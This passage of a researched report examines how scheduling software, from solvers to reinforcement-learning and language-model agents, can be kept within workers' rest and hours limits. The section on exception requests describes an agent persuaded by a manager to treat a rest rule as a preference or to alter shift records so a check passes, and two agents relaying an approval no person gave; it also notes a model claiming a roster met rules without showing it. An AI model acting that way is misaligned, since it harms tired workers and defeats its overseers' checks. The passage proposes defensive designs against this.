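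Bowden's program enforces its alertness floor with penalties, so it cannot guarantee that a schedule will meet the floor, although the reported schedules did. Airlines can enforce a floor more strictly during crew pairing, the step that combines flights into trips for crews. *Airline crew pairing with fatigue* (Yildiz, Gzara and Elhedhli, 2017) added fatigue to this step. Pairing software often builds a trip one flight at a time, so it can track the alertness value as it adds flights and discard the trip as soon as the value falls below the floor, which keeps such trips out of the final roster.

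An optimizer also tends to exploit errors in the model that predicts alertness. Among thousands of possible rosters, the cheapest one that meets the alertness floor is often one for which the model overestimates alertness, for example because it assumes a nap that the crew will not take. The floor should therefore supplement the limits on hours, not replace them.

### Breaks based on heart rate

A wristband can measure physical strain instead of predicting it. *Physiology-Informed Optimization of Work–Rest Schedules* describes a system, tested with data from three building sites, that measures how far a worker's heart rate has risen from its resting level toward its maximum. For someone with a resting rate of 65 beats per minute and a maximum of 185, a rate of 113 is 40% of the way, which the study counts as high strain.

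The system uses these readings to propose breaks and estimate how much each would help. An integer program then selects from them, subject to rules on spacing and total time. Workers needed at least one break on 92% of measured days. The most common total was 5 to 15 minutes a day, but the average was about 40 minutes, so some workers must have needed far more than others. With breaks capped at 30 minutes a day, the program kept 84% of the proposed breaks, mostly by shortening them, and average strain fell by about eight percentage points.

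That fall is a prediction, because the breaks were simulated. The cap also reverses the usual priorities by making the employer's time budget the hard constraint and the worker's need for rest the soft one.

*Optimizing Construction Work–Rest Schedules and Worker Reassignment Utilizing Wristband Physiological Data* (Abuwarda et al., 2024) describes a program that combines breaks with changes of task. Using wristband data from health studies and a hypothetical building schedule, the program gave one worker two 20-minute breaks, gave others two five-minute breaks, and moved eight workers to different tasks.

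Continuous heart-rate monitoring reduces workers' privacy. Heart rate also rises with fever, anxiety and pregnancy, so an employer can learn much more from the record than who needs a break. A scheduler that minimizes cost will also use the data to give more shifts to a worker who needs ten minutes of rest a day than to one who needs 40.

An employer can reduce these risks by having the wristband do the calculation and send only a request for a break, and by leaving the cost of breaks out of the scheduler's objective. A 15-minute break for everyone would meet the most common daily need without any data collection, but would not be enough for workers under the greatest strain.

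### What a penalty permits

Suppose a scheduler sets a penalty of €100 for each hour of missing rest and €5,000 for a cancelled trip. If the only available driver is two hours short of rest, the scheduler sends her, because the penalty is only €200. It would send her even if she had no rest at all, since the penalty for missing all 11 required hours is only €1,100.

The penalty would have to exceed €2,500 an hour to prevent the two-hour breach and €30,000 an hour to prevent a ten-minute one. If the firm later wins a contract on which a cancelled trip costs €20,000, both figures quadruple, while a hard constraint would need no change.

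Penalties are still useful above a hard minimum. A firm could require 11 hours of rest and charge €20 for each hour by which a rest falls short of 14:

rest ≥ 14 − short, with 0 ≤ short ≤ 3

The scheduler would then give longer rests when the schedule easily allows them, but could never give less than 11 hours. This also makes the legal minimum less likely to become routine.

### When no roster fits

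There are good reasons to want some flexibility. In an emergency, strict limits can do more harm than a tired worker would. People also need different amounts of rest, so ten and a half hours may be plenty for one person and too little for another. And if a scheduler only reports "infeasible", the supervisor has to solve the problem by telephone, where nothing checks the limits.

Individual differences are the weakest of these reasons, because the scheduler rarely has data on who copes well with short rest, and tired people misjudge their own condition. At most, these differences justify letting workers stop early.

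Infeasibility is often a result of how the programmer wrote the problem. If the scheduler must fill every shift and respect every rest, it fails as soon as two people are ill. It can instead have a variable u(j) that equals 1 when nobody covers job j:

Σ x(w, j) + u(j) = 1

where the sum runs over all workers. The objective charges €5,000 for each uncovered job, and the rest rule stays hard. The problem now always has a solution that respects everyone's future rest, because in the worst case the scheduler leaves all the jobs uncovered. The supervisor gets a list of the jobs that need a decision instead of an error message.

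The firm can also decide in advance what gives way first. A reasonable order would be:

1. Preferences and cost targets.
2. The work itself, which the firm can postpone, shorten, pass to another company or cancel.
3. Extra time that the law reserves for unforeseen events, such as the two hours for an American truck driver caught in a snowstorm.
4. The firm's own limits where they are stricter than the law, and only with an override.

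The scheduler should exhaust each step before moving to the next, and it should have no access to the third step while it plans. Legal minimums are not on the list, so breaking one would require an emergency exception in the law.

If nobody approves an exception, the job should not run by default. That works for a parcel delivery or a flight that has not left, but not for a flight already in the air or an intensive care unit full of patients, where stopping would be more dangerous than continuing. Such workplaces need people on standby, and the scheduler should call them in by default before anyone has to extend a shift.

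### Overrides and a hard constraint that can break

The scheduler should record who approved an override, why, how far past the limit the worker will go and when the permission ends. It should also schedule extra rest afterward. The approver should preferably not be the person who would have to explain a cancelled trip, and the worker should be able to refuse. Many overrides in the same department suggest that it is short of staff, much as India's repeated extensions of its relaxed pilot rules suggest that airlines have not adapted to the full rules.

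Scheduling software can also repeat a one-time exception in later schedules. Workday's *Concept* (2024), a page in the guide to the company's scheduling product, says that the program creates only schedules that respect its fixed hard constraints, with one exception. A "consistency" setting makes new schedules resemble those of the previous week or two. If a manager has manually changed an earlier shift in a way that breaks a rule on shift length or meals, the program may carry the violation forward. For example, if a manager extends a shift to 14 hours because of a snowstorm, the next schedule could include another 14-hour shift even though the storm has passed.

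The minimum rest between shifts is also a fixed constraint, and the exception does not mention it. But customers can make maximum weekly hours either a hard constraint or an objective weighted from 0 to 100, where 0 switches it off.

The product responds more sensibly when no schedule satisfies every hard constraint. It may relax the demand for labor and the minimum weekly hours, it leaves out shifts that nobody can work, and it shows managers where coverage is missing. A scheduler that copies past weeks could treat overrides just as carefully by ignoring any shift that needed one.

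### How large should a buffer be?

Many overrides become necessary because something runs late, so a firm can avoid them by planning below the limit. Suppose the limit is 13 hours and the firm plans a duty of 12. If the actual length is normally distributed around the plan with a standard deviation of 45 minutes, the one-hour margin is 1.33 standard deviations, and the duty breaks the limit about 9% of the time.

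To reduce the risk to 1%, the margin has to be 2.33 standard deviations, or 105 minutes:

planned duty + 2.33 × 45 minutes ≤ 13 hours

The longest plan allowed is then about 11 hours and 15 minutes. This calculation assumes that duties finish early as often as late and that very long delays are rare. Real delays may follow a different pattern, which would change the answer considerably.

| Assumption about delays | Overruns with a 12-hour plan | Longest plan with 1% overruns |
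|---|---|---|
| Normal, zero on average, standard deviation 45 minutes | 9% | 11 h 15 min |
| The same, but 20 minutes late on average | 19% | 10 h 55 min |
| Normal, zero on average, standard deviation 78 minutes | 22% | 9 h 59 min |
| Never early, occasionally very late (exponential), standard deviation 45 minutes | 26% | 9 h 33 min |

Total delay varies more when the individual delays have a common cause. If the delays of three flights each have a standard deviation of 26 minutes, the standard deviation of their total is 45 minutes when the delays are independent and 78 minutes when one storm delays all three equally. A firm should therefore calculate its buffer from its own records, separately for winter and summer, rather than from a textbook curve.

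An operator can also keep spare crews. With 200 such duties a day and 12-hour plans, it would have about 18 overruns a day under the first assumption. If delays on different duties were independent, 28 standby crews would be enough on 99 days out of 100. With shorter plans, the same work would take about 14 more duties a day but only six standby crews, for a total of 20 extra crews instead of 28. The larger reserve would still be better in a flu outbreak or a storm that delays everyone.

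### Hours the scheduler cannot see

Even a roster with a generous buffer can leave people exhausted if they work or travel during their time off. In English hospitals, for instance, managers could not see the extra shifts that staff took through an agency. An employer can ask about other jobs and subtract those hours from its own limit. But workers who need both incomes may not answer honestly if doing so means losing shifts.

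Commuting is easier to include. Suppose a worker needs eight hours for sleep and an hour and a half for meals and washing, and each journey takes c hours. The minimum rest in hours then becomes

max(11, 9.5 + 2c)

Eleven hours of rest is just enough for a worker with a 45-minute journey, but a worker with a 90-minute journey needs 12 and a half. The American rules for passenger pilots similarly require an eight-hour sleep opportunity within the ten-hour rest. An employer that uses such a formula should make sure that the scheduler does not favor people who live nearby.

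Limiting the hours of drivers and couriers who use several apps requires a total that no single company can calculate. New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission, which licenses taxi drivers and drivers for apps such as Uber and Lyft, limits the time they may carry passengers to ten hours in any 24 and 60 hours in a week. Companies must send the commission their trip records, so it can add up a driver's hours across all of them. A driver who reaches the limit on one app cannot legally continue on another.

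The same approach could work for delivery platforms if a regulator or a shared service kept the total and told each app only whether a courier may accept another order. The apps would not need to know where else the courier had worked. But New York's count covers only trips for companies that report to the commission, so a driver who has just finished a night shift in a warehouse can still start with all ten hours available.

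## Can learned schedulers and language-model agents be kept within limits?

Adding up a courier's hours across every app helps only if the software that assigns the work keeps the total within the limit. In a mathematical solver with that limit as a hard constraint, a roster that exceeds it doesn't count as a solution. A learned scheduler or a language model produces whatever its training has made likely. Training can make an illegal roster very unlikely, but ruling it out requires a safeguard outside the model.

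Firms still have reasons to use these systems. Chandrasekaran (2026) points out in *Latency-Aware Bid Acceptance under Operational Feasibility* that freight brokers often have to accept or reject a load within seconds. A trained system answers quickly because the slow computation was done during training. Renggli and colleagues suggest adapting hospital rosters to changing conditions with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. However, eight of the 21 Swiss nursing staff and supervisors they interviewed worried about reliability and the loss of human oversight.

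### What a penalty teaches

In reinforcement learning, the system gives each possible choice a probability, picks one and receives a score. Training raises the probability of choices that score well. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes a factory scheduler whose training includes this penalty in every situation s:

penalty = λ × Σ π(a | s)

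Here π(a | s) is the probability of choice a, the sum runs over the invalid choices, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system learns to give invalid choices a probability near zero. If that probability is one in 10,000 per shift, a hospital that fills 2,000 shifts a week can expect a breach about every five weeks. The probability may be higher during a flu outbreak unlike anything in the training data.

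Chandrasekaran's simulation of truck dispatch shows the difference between a penalty and a hard limit. In an earlier version, accepting a load that no driver could legally carry cost nothing, and the program merely logged it. The current version charges $10 for each such load, which a system that ignores drivers' hours can make up with profits elsewhere. But a truck moves only if a fixed check finds a driver who can legally take the load, so no simulated driver exceeds the coded hours, whatever the fee. The check applies a simplified form of the American daily limits and does not track weekly totals.

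Constrained reinforcement learning goes further than a simple penalty by limiting the average number of breaches. If the limit is one short rest per 100 shifts, a firm with 10,000 shifts a year may have 100 short rests, and many may fall on the same person. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (Bi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at zero, which would rule out every breach if training achieved it exactly, but replaces that condition with penalties to make training practical.

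### Removing illegal choices

Action masking removes illegal choices before the system picks. Suppose a learned scheduler gives Ana a 60% chance of getting a shift, Ben 30% and Chloe 10%. If Ana has had too little rest, the mask sets her chance to zero and rescales the others to 75% and 25%. The system then cannot pick her, however strongly training favors her. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) adds that a mask can speed up training, because the system no longer has to use penalties to learn which choices are invalid.

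*Prospective Action-Resource Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Electric HGV Fleets* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies masking to electric trucks under British drivers' hours rules. At each charging station, a truck can rest or drive to one of the next three stations, with or without charging there. The program removes any trip that would exceed the limits on continuous or daily driving. If the driver cannot reach the next station within those limits, the driver must rest.

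The researchers trained the system on simulated trips by 20 trucks travelling 794 km from Folkestone to Glasgow. At the assumed speed of 82 km/h, the trip takes about 9.7 hours of driving, more than the standard nine-hour daily limit, so each driver needs a long rest on the way. The trucks arrived after 24.9 hours on average, 1.8 hours faster than under the plan from a mathematical solver with limited computing time, and charging cost £37 less per truck.

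The mask enforces only what the programmers put into it. The simulation counts uninterrupted queueing and charging at one station as rest, although a driver who has to watch the queue may not be resting. It also assumes a constant speed, so a traffic jam could push a real driver past a limit that the simulated driver stayed within.

### A legal choice that leads to a dead end

A truck driver at a station can always stop and rest, but a control room needs someone on duty. Suppose Ana has worked Tuesday and Wednesday nights, and Chloe is on leave until Saturday. The rules require 11 hours between shifts and allow at most three nights in a row. The scheduler must fill Thursday night. It can legally assign either Ana or Ben, and Ana is cheaper.

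| Thursday night | Friday day | Friday night |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Nobody |
| Ben | Ana | Ben |

If the scheduler picks Ana, Ben has to work the Friday day shift because Ana has just finished. The mask then removes everyone from Friday night, because it would be Ana's fourth night in a row and Ben would have had only eight hours off. The mask allowed each choice, but together the choices left a shift that nobody can legally cover.

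If the scheduler checks only one shift ahead, it misses the problem, because Ben can still cover Friday's day shift. If it checks two shifts ahead, it finds the problem and gives Thursday night to Ben instead. *LMask* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal mask as one that allows a choice only if at least one legal way to complete the whole plan remains afterward.

If the firm also required two nights off after a run of night shifts, Ana could not work during the day on Friday, and no choice on Thursday would lead to full legal cover. The scheduler would then detect the shortage on Thursday instead of Friday night, which would give the manager more time to find a fourth worker.

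The ideal mask can be hard to calculate. For delivery routes with fixed arrival times, Bi and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Li and colleagues therefore look only one or two steps ahead. When their system reaches a dead end, it goes back a step, removes the choice that led there and tries another. Almost all the routes it produced for artificial test problems were legal.

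However, their system can go back only a limited number of times. After that, it lifts the mask to finish the route, even if this breaks a constraint. That may be acceptable when the result is a late parcel, but a rostering system should leave the shift uncovered instead.

Strict masks can also make training harder. In one type of routing problem, Bi and colleagues found that a strict mask removed more than 60% of the possible next stops, which kept the system from learning good routes. Engineers can loosen the mask during training, when nobody works the schedules, but should restore it before the system issues real rosters.

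### Blocking and repairing

*Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a shield lets the system choose first and intervenes only when the choice breaks a rule. The shield can block the choice or replace it with a permitted one. If it checks the whole roster before publication, it can also catch Friday's uncovered shift.

Blocking is easier to guarantee than repair. Bi and colleagues trained a system to repair illegal routes in about ten steps, where earlier methods needed thousands, but ten steps may not be enough to find a legal route. *AI2STOW* (2025), a study of loading container ships, recommends a mathematical solver as a reliable last step. For rosters, the shield must also be able to withhold the roster when repair fails.

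Splitting a scheduling problem between programs can also leave the second program with no workable solution. In *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning*, Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues (2025) first used a solver to decide when a car-parts factory would make each product, then compared several methods, including reinforcement learning, for assigning workers. They split the task because solving both parts together often failed to produce a usable plan in a reasonable time. But a production plan made without the workers' medical restrictions may require a machine to run when nobody can safely operate it. The second program then needs a way to return the plan to the solver for revision.

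### Language models that write the roster themselves

A language model can state a rest rule correctly and still break it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers judged AI answers to job tasks, one of which was to write a weekend hotel roster with 12 hours of rest between shifts. One answer included a claim that the roster met the rest rules but did not show the hours. A better answer listed every shift and every gap, so a manager could check it.

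*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, August 2026) tested 13 language models on 1,132 scheduling problems, including 80 one-week rosters for 25 nurses. The models had to answer without tools or written reasoning. Each roster appeared once in plain wording and once with the rules reworded and reordered. The table shows the share of rosters that met every hard constraint.

| Model | Plain wording | Reworded and reordered |
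|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 85% | 85% |
| Qwen 3.5, three sizes | 65–78% | 60–63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 4% |
| Six others, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Even GPT-5.5 produced illegal rosters for about one ward in 11 when the wording changed but the rules stayed the same. It produced no valid rosters for the 18 hardest four-week nurse scheduling problems. Across all types of scheduling problem, changing only the order of the rules affected the number of violations by more than chance would explain in five models, but not in GPT-5.5.

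These models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, especially if they can reason at length. But a high score does not guarantee that the next roster will be legal. A firm can check that roster with an ordinary program, and checking it takes far less computation than creating it.

### Letting a solver do the scheduling

*StaffPro* (2025), a language-model agent for assigning staff to tasks, uses a separate algorithm to build the schedule. Its designers wrote that simply prompting a language model for a schedule "would hardly produce good results". In this kind of design, the language model turns a manager's request into constraints, and the algorithm looks for a roster that meets them.

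Using a solver can help a language model follow hard scheduling rules. In an October 2026 experiment, *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 15 nurse-rostering problems written in ordinary language. When the model was asked directly for a roster, only two answers met all the hard rules, and ten contained no usable roster. When it wrote a program for a solver, all 15 rosters met the rules, and nine were the best possible. Three other methods that used a solver also met the rules every time, and a fourth did so on 13 of the 15 problems.

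With only 15 problems, a perfect result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18%. Sharma and Sharma got much worse results when they had nine models write solver programs for the 80 one-week rosters, with no model producing valid rosters for more than about 10%. The three Qwen models did far better when they wrote the rosters themselves. Part of the difference between the two studies may come from Goel and colleagues using a newer model, Gemini, with extra reasoning and up to an hour of solver time. With the default amount of reasoning, all their methods struggled with the nurse rosters.

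A solver guarantees only the constraints it is given. On 435 other problems, Goel and colleagues found that wrong translations led to an answer better than the true optimum about twice as often as to a worse one, usually because the model had left out a constraint. In the control room, a missing rest rule would likewise appear as a saving, so a manager who looks only at cost might think the new system was working well.

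The firm should therefore write its permanent limits into the solver once and give the language model no way to edit them. The model can then translate temporary requests for the solver, such as Ben's need to be free on Friday. An independent checker should test the finished roster against the original limits, because a check based on the model's translation would miss any rule the translation left out.

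### Rule checks for truck dispatch

Companies have begun to sell similar checks for trucking. In October 2026, the software company BeyondTrucks presented a Compatibility Engine at a trade conference. *BeyondTrucks Adds Rules Checks to Dispatch* (Lockridge, 2026) describes how the engine checks assignments against rules that each fleet defines. These rules can cover drivers' qualifications and availability, equipment, legal compliance and cargo. For example, fleets may need to know whether a driver has completed a refinery's safety orientation or trained for bear encounters in Alaska.

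BeyondTrucks says the engine checks both dispatchers' assignments and its own AI's recommendations. Applying the same rules to both makes sense, because otherwise a dispatcher could enter by hand an assignment the AI was not allowed to suggest. The company also says a dispatcher must consider more than 50 factors per load on average, and that it has seen up to 400 types of driver qualification in chemical hauling alone.

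These figures show why a fleet might want such a tool, but they do not measure how many illegal assignments it prevents. Because each fleet defines the rules, the tool can miss a limit that nobody entered. A buyer should ask whether the tool reads drivers' remaining hours from their current logs, and whether it blocks an illegal assignment or only warns the dispatcher. The buyer should also ask whether it plans beyond the current load, since a legal trip can leave a driver with too few hours for the next one.

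### When someone asks for an exception

The nurse-roster experiments gave each model one complete request, but a manager at work can repeat a request, add reasons or plead. If Chloe calls in sick on Saturday night, the manager may tell the scheduling agent that Ana is happy to come in, that it is just this once and that the control room cannot stay empty. The agent may then treat the rest rule as a preference.

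Language models sometimes make this mistake without any pressure. In Goel and colleagues' travel-planning tests, the system treated 5 of 116 hard constraints as preferences. None of the five errors spoiled a plan, but such errors would matter more in a roster. If the system misread each of a firm's 20 hard rules at the same rate, independently of the others, it would misread at least one 59% of the time.

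Instructing the agent to be strict may help, but the decision would still depend on a model that the manager can try to persuade. In a safer design, the agent can propose a roster but not publish it. A separate program publishes the roster only if it passes every check. Even if the manager persuades the agent to propose Ana's night shift, the program will not publish that roster.

The agent should also not be able to change the records the check uses. Ana finished at 15:00, so a shift starting at 23:00 would give her eight hours of rest. If the manager could get the agent to record that she left at noon, the same shift would appear to follow 11 hours of rest and pass the check.

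A genuine emergency may still justify an override. The agent can prepare the request, but a named person should approve it through their own login. The same applies when another company's dispatch agent requests an exception and writes that a supervisor has agreed. That claim is unverified unless the approval is in the carrier's own system. Without this rule, two agents could relay to each other an approval that no person gave.

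Requests that make the schedule safer need less proof. If Ana writes that she slept only three hours, the agent should be able to take her off the shift immediately, but a message from the manager that Ana feels fine should change nothing.

The agent can still help the manager by looking for a rested worker or showing which tasks can wait until morning. It should check the limits before it contacts anyone, because Ana may find it hard to refuse a shift once the agent has offered it.

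## How can violations be found before a scheduler goes live?

A program that blocks illegal rosters can contain wrong rules or work from wrong records, so a firm should test the scheduler and its checks together before anyone works its rosters. American passenger railroads already do part of this because the law requires them to score their crews' schedules with a fatigue model, then change or justify those that score badly.

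### How passenger railroads test their schedules

The duty comes from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Hours of Service of Railroad Employees* (2011), which covers engineers and conductors on commuter and intercity trains. The current text, in eCFR's *Analysis of work schedules; submissions; FRA review and approval of submissions*, sets out the procedure:

1. The railroad takes one cycle of each schedule, meaning the period after which it repeats, and scores it with an approved fatigue model.
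2. If a schedule crosses the model's threshold, the railroad reports it and reduces the fatigue. If it cannot reduce the fatigue enough, it must explain why it needs the schedule anyway.
3. The agency reviews these schedules and raises any objections within 120 days. It also audits railroads every two years.
4. If a later change could push a schedule past the threshold, the railroad repeats the analysis and submits it before using the new schedule. It need not wait for approval, but it may not use a schedule that the agency has rejected.

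The agency has approved two models, FAID and FAST, a scheduling tool built on the SAFTE model. A schedule fails if the FAST score is 70 or lower, or the FAID score is 72 or higher, for at least 20% of the time worked in a duty. A conductor on a ten-hour duty can score below 70 on FAST for an hour and 50 minutes and still pass.

Schedules that run entirely between 4 a.m. and 8 p.m. need no analysis. Neither does a night duty that fits inside a longer one that has already passed, as long as the railroad takes the same measures against fatigue for both. Such measures include a break of at least 90 minutes for a nap, separate pools of reserve staff for mornings and evenings, and a ban on calling reserves to work between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m.

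### A threshold that moved

The agency first proposed a FAID threshold of 60. Industry groups tested it on existing schedules and found that 10.6% of the daytime ones failed, although the agency had expected 2.5%. The railroads had asked for a threshold of 90, but the agency raised it to 72, which reduced the failures to 2.11%.

Testing a limit on real schedules before it takes effect is good practice, but it creates pressure to move the limit until the schedules pass. The agency's statistical argument for a FAID limit of 72 is not strong. A FAST score of 70 corresponds to an average FAID score of about 63, and 72 is the upper end of the 99% confidence range for that average. The range describes uncertainty about the average, and individual schedules vary much more, so it doesn't support the agency's conclusion that a schedule has only a 1% chance of failing wrongly. In the agency's own equation,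 FAID = 149 − 1.227 × FAST, a FAID score of 72 corresponds to a FAST score of about 63, so railroads that choose FAID would face a looser test than those that choose FAST.

*Results of FAST-FAID Fatigue Model Calibration* (Sherry and Philbrick, 2016) reports a different relationship in 101 commuter-rail schedules, where a FAID score of 72 corresponded to an average FAST score of about 86. That would make FAID the stricter test. The agency had earlier rejected an industry analysis of 101 schedules because it was unclear how the railroads had chosen them and the analysis included no accident data. Since a schedule can pass one model and fail the other, a cautious employer could run both and examine any schedule that fails either.

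### What the rail rule has achieved

Passenger crews already had little fatigue when the rule was written. A diary study by the Federal Railroad Administration (2011) found that passenger crews were acceptably alert for more than 97% of their working time, although only 21% of the people invited took part. The law covering freight crews requires no fatigue scoring, even though their FAST scores were below 90 during 73% of their working time, compared with 14% for passenger crews.

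The agency estimated that the rule would cost $2.1 million over 20 years. Applying the freight limits to passenger crews would have cost $75.5 million, mostly to train additional staff. Railroads expected to pay far more, and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority alone predicted at least $5 million a year, though that was before the agency raised the FAID threshold.

Few schedules now seem to need new analysis. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Hours of Service Regulations*, a paperwork estimate from about the end of 2024, forecasts three analyses and three plans to reduce fatigue each year from 36 railroads. These forecasts do not show whether the rule prevents accidents. Accident statistics may never show it either, because the agency valued the deaths prevented over 20 years at about $408,000, or 0.07 of a death at $6 million per life.

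Such an analysis can miss fatigue caused by a change of schedule, as a later crash shows. In December 2013, a Metro-North engineer in New York nodded off and took a 30 mph curve at 82 mph, and four people died. Claims Journal's *Sleep-Deprived Engineer’s Caused Bronx Commuter Train Derailment* (2014) reports that investigators blamed undiagnosed sleep apnea and a drastic shift in his work schedule. Because the railroad analyses each cycle separately, two schedules can each pass the test even if moving from one to the other leaves a worker exhausted.

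Undiagnosed sleep apnea also led to crashes at stations in Hoboken in 2016 and Brooklyn in 2017, according to SMART Union's *NTSB finds nearly identical cause of two commuter rail accidents*. NTSB's *End-of-Track Collisions at Terminal Stations* (2018) reports one death and 208 injuries. A fatigue model could not have found the disorder, which only medical screening can detect.

The rule also assumes that schedules repeat. A scheduler that produces a different roster every week has no cycle to analyse, and an objection that arrives after 120 days is too late. In 2010, a working group of railroads, unions and officials supported the idea of software to link crew assignment to duty records and a fatigue model, and warn the railroad before it assigned someone likely to be too tired. Most passenger railroads did not yet keep suitable electronic records, but the agency now estimates that 95% of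 duty records across the rail industry are electronic, so that obstacle has largely gone.

### An order for the tests

A fatigue score alone is not enough to test an automated scheduler. The table lists tests in order, from the easiest to repeat to those that involve real workers.

| Test | What it finds | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checker | Coding errors, rules the scheduler has lost | Limits nobody wrote down, false records | Established in software engineering |
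| Edge cases | Errors with clocks, dates and split rests | Cases nobody thought of | Established in software engineering |
| Generated cases and formal proof | Unexpected combinations | Misreadings of the law | Established for software, mostly research for hours rules |
| Replay of past months | Odd contracts, gaps in records, old violations | Events that have not happened yet | Used by regulators and researchers |
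| Simulated delays and absences | Thin buffers, bad emergency repairs | Conditions left out of the simulation | Common in transport planning |
| Fatigue scoring | Legal but exhausting rosters | Illness, poor sleep, individual differences | Required of US passenger railroads |
| Parallel run | Unwritten rules, differences from the old system | How people cope with the new rosters | Common when firms replace software |
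| Limited release | Real sleep, commutes and delays | Rare events | Common for software, less so with fatigue reports |

Using all eight together, in this order, is only a proposal. A firm with a simple roster could shorten the list, but it should keep the independent checker and the edge cases, which take little work.

### A checker with its own authors

The people who write the independent checker should work from the law and the firm's agreements, not from the scheduler's code, because otherwise they may copy its mistakes.

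Two careful programmers can interpret the rail rule differently. The regulation applies the 20% test to "the time worked in a duty tour", while one passage of the agency's explanation applies it to working time "during the schedule". Suppose a conductor works five ten-hour duties in a week and scores below 70 for three hours of one of them. That is 30% of the duty, which fails, but 6% of the week, which would pass. If one programmer used the regulation and the other used the explanation, their programs would give different answers, and a lawyer could settle which was right. But if both used the explanation, both programs would pass the schedule, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

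The firm also has to test the checker, because one that reports no problems may have stopped working. A tester can take a legal roster, cut one rest period from 11 hours to 10 and see whether the checker flags it, then repeat the test with a violation of each of the other rules.

### Clocks, borders and split rests

Errors often occur where a simple calculation stops being valid. The cases in the table assume at least 11 hours of rest, shifts of at most 13 hours and at most 60 hours of work in any seven days. The split-rest case falls under the American truck rules.

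| Case | Careless calculation | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from 19:00 to 08:00 on the night the clocks go back | 13 hours, legal | 14 hours, illegal |
| Rest from 23:00 to 09:00 on the same night | 10 hours, illegal | 11 hours, legal |
| Finish at 22:00 in London, start at 09:00 the next day in Paris | 11 hours of rest, legal | 10 hours, illegal |
| Night shift from Monday 22:00 to Tuesday 06:00, next shift on Tuesday at 16:00 | 34 hours of rest if the program dates the whole shift to Monday | 10 hours, illegal |
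| Seven hours in the sleeper berth and two hours off duty | Each part is long enough, legal | Nine hours in total, illegal |
| 54 hours from Tuesday to Sunday, then 12 hours on Monday in a new roster | 12 hours, legal | 66 hours in seven days, illegal |

Testers should also try values just inside and just outside each limit, such as rests of 11 hours and 10 hours 59 minutes when the minimum is 11 hours. The tests should include legal rosters too, because managers may switch off a checker that keeps rejecting them.

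Another useful test case is a worker with no recorded history. The program should prompt for the time a new employee last worked instead of treating her as rested.

### Trying every roster, or proving there is no bad one

If the problem is small, a computer can test every possible roster. The control room with Ana, Ben and Chloe has 4,782,969 possible rosters for one week. In a legal roster, anyone can take the first shift, and each of the next 13 can go to either of the two people who did not work the shift before it, so there are 3 × 2^13, or 24,576, legal rosters. If the checker accepts exactly the same 24,576 rosters as the scheduler's inequalities, the two programs agree on every possible roster for that week.

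If the manager repeats the chosen roster every week, whoever works on Sunday night can no longer work the day shift on Monday, and only 16,386 rosters remain legal. The other 8,190, a third of those that passed as single weeks, break the rest rule only between the end of one week and the start of the next, so tests of single weeks would never reveal these violations.

If the team also takes over the evening shift, there are more than ten billion possible rosters. Testers can have a program generate random rosters, mostly close to the limits, and compare the scheduler's verdicts with the checker's. They can also look for verdicts that make no sense. Swapping two workers with identical histories should not change the verdict, and lengthening a shift should never make an illegally short rest legal.

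If the set of rules is small, a formal tool can prove that no violations exist, which testing a sample of rosters cannot do. The tester has the tool search for a roster that satisfies the scheduler's conditions but contains a rest shorter than 11 hours. With the old inequalities and the new evening shift, it could return a roster in which Ana works an evening and then the next morning. After the programmer corrects the code, the tester runs the tool again, and it either finds another violation or proves that none exists for the number of workers and days tested.

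The proof does not cover longer periods, which matters for limits such as Europe's weekly-rest rules. The tool also cannot check whether the programmer has understood the law.

### Replaying past months

The firm can run its checker on rosters from past months, using the hours people actually worked. This may uncover violations that nobody had noticed, as happened when Air India changed its crew software. It also reveals gaps in the records that the firm can fill before the scheduler goes live.

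Replay has also helped regulators. Before the passenger-rail rule, a consultant scored railroads' July 2009 schedules for fatigue. Most passed, and most of those that failed included late-night work, so the agency exempted daytime schedules.

A test can miss violations if its records are incomplete. When Rodrigues and colleagues scored Brazilian airline rosters, they excluded standby duty at home. An employer that tests its own scheduler should include it, because someone waiting for a call at 3 a.m. may sleep badly even if no call comes.

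The firm can also have the new scheduler plan the same past months. That comparison is less certain because the recorded sick calls and delays happened under the old rosters. Under the new schedule, a flight that ran late in March might have had a different crew.

### Simulating the bad days

A simulation can add delays and absences from the firm's records to a planned roster and then run the scheduler to repair the roster.

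Suppose each of the three control room workers is absent on 5% of days, independently of the others. At least two are then away on 0.7% of days, or two or three days a year, and a single remaining worker cannot legally cover both shifts. If flu raises the absence rate to 15%, this happens on 6% of days. The tester needs to check whether the scheduler responds by leaving a shift uncovered and alerting the supervisor, or by cutting the remaining worker's rest short to fill the gap.

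Simulations also make it possible to estimate how often breaches occur. If a scheduler issues an illegal roster with probability p, the chance that n independent rosters contain none is

(1 − p)^n

If 0.1% of a scheduler's rosters breached a limit, a random sample of 3,000 would contain no breaches about 5% of the time. Finding no breaches in 3,000 rosters therefore supports a breach rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. For n rosters without a breach, the upper bound is about 3/n.

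A scheduler can pass this test and still produce illegal rosters. At a firm that publishes 50 rosters a week, a breach rate of 0.1% would mean two or three illegal rosters a year, yet the scheduler would have a 5% chance of passing. Supporting a rate below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean rosters. If testers find a breach, they should restart the count with new rosters once the programmer has fixed the fault, because rerunning the old ones only shows that the known fault has gone.

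The calculation also requires the rosters to be independent. If a tester makes 3,000 rosters by slightly varying 30 real weeks, the firm may learn little more from them than from the original 30. Thirty rosters without a violation support only the claim that the violation rate is below about 9.5%.

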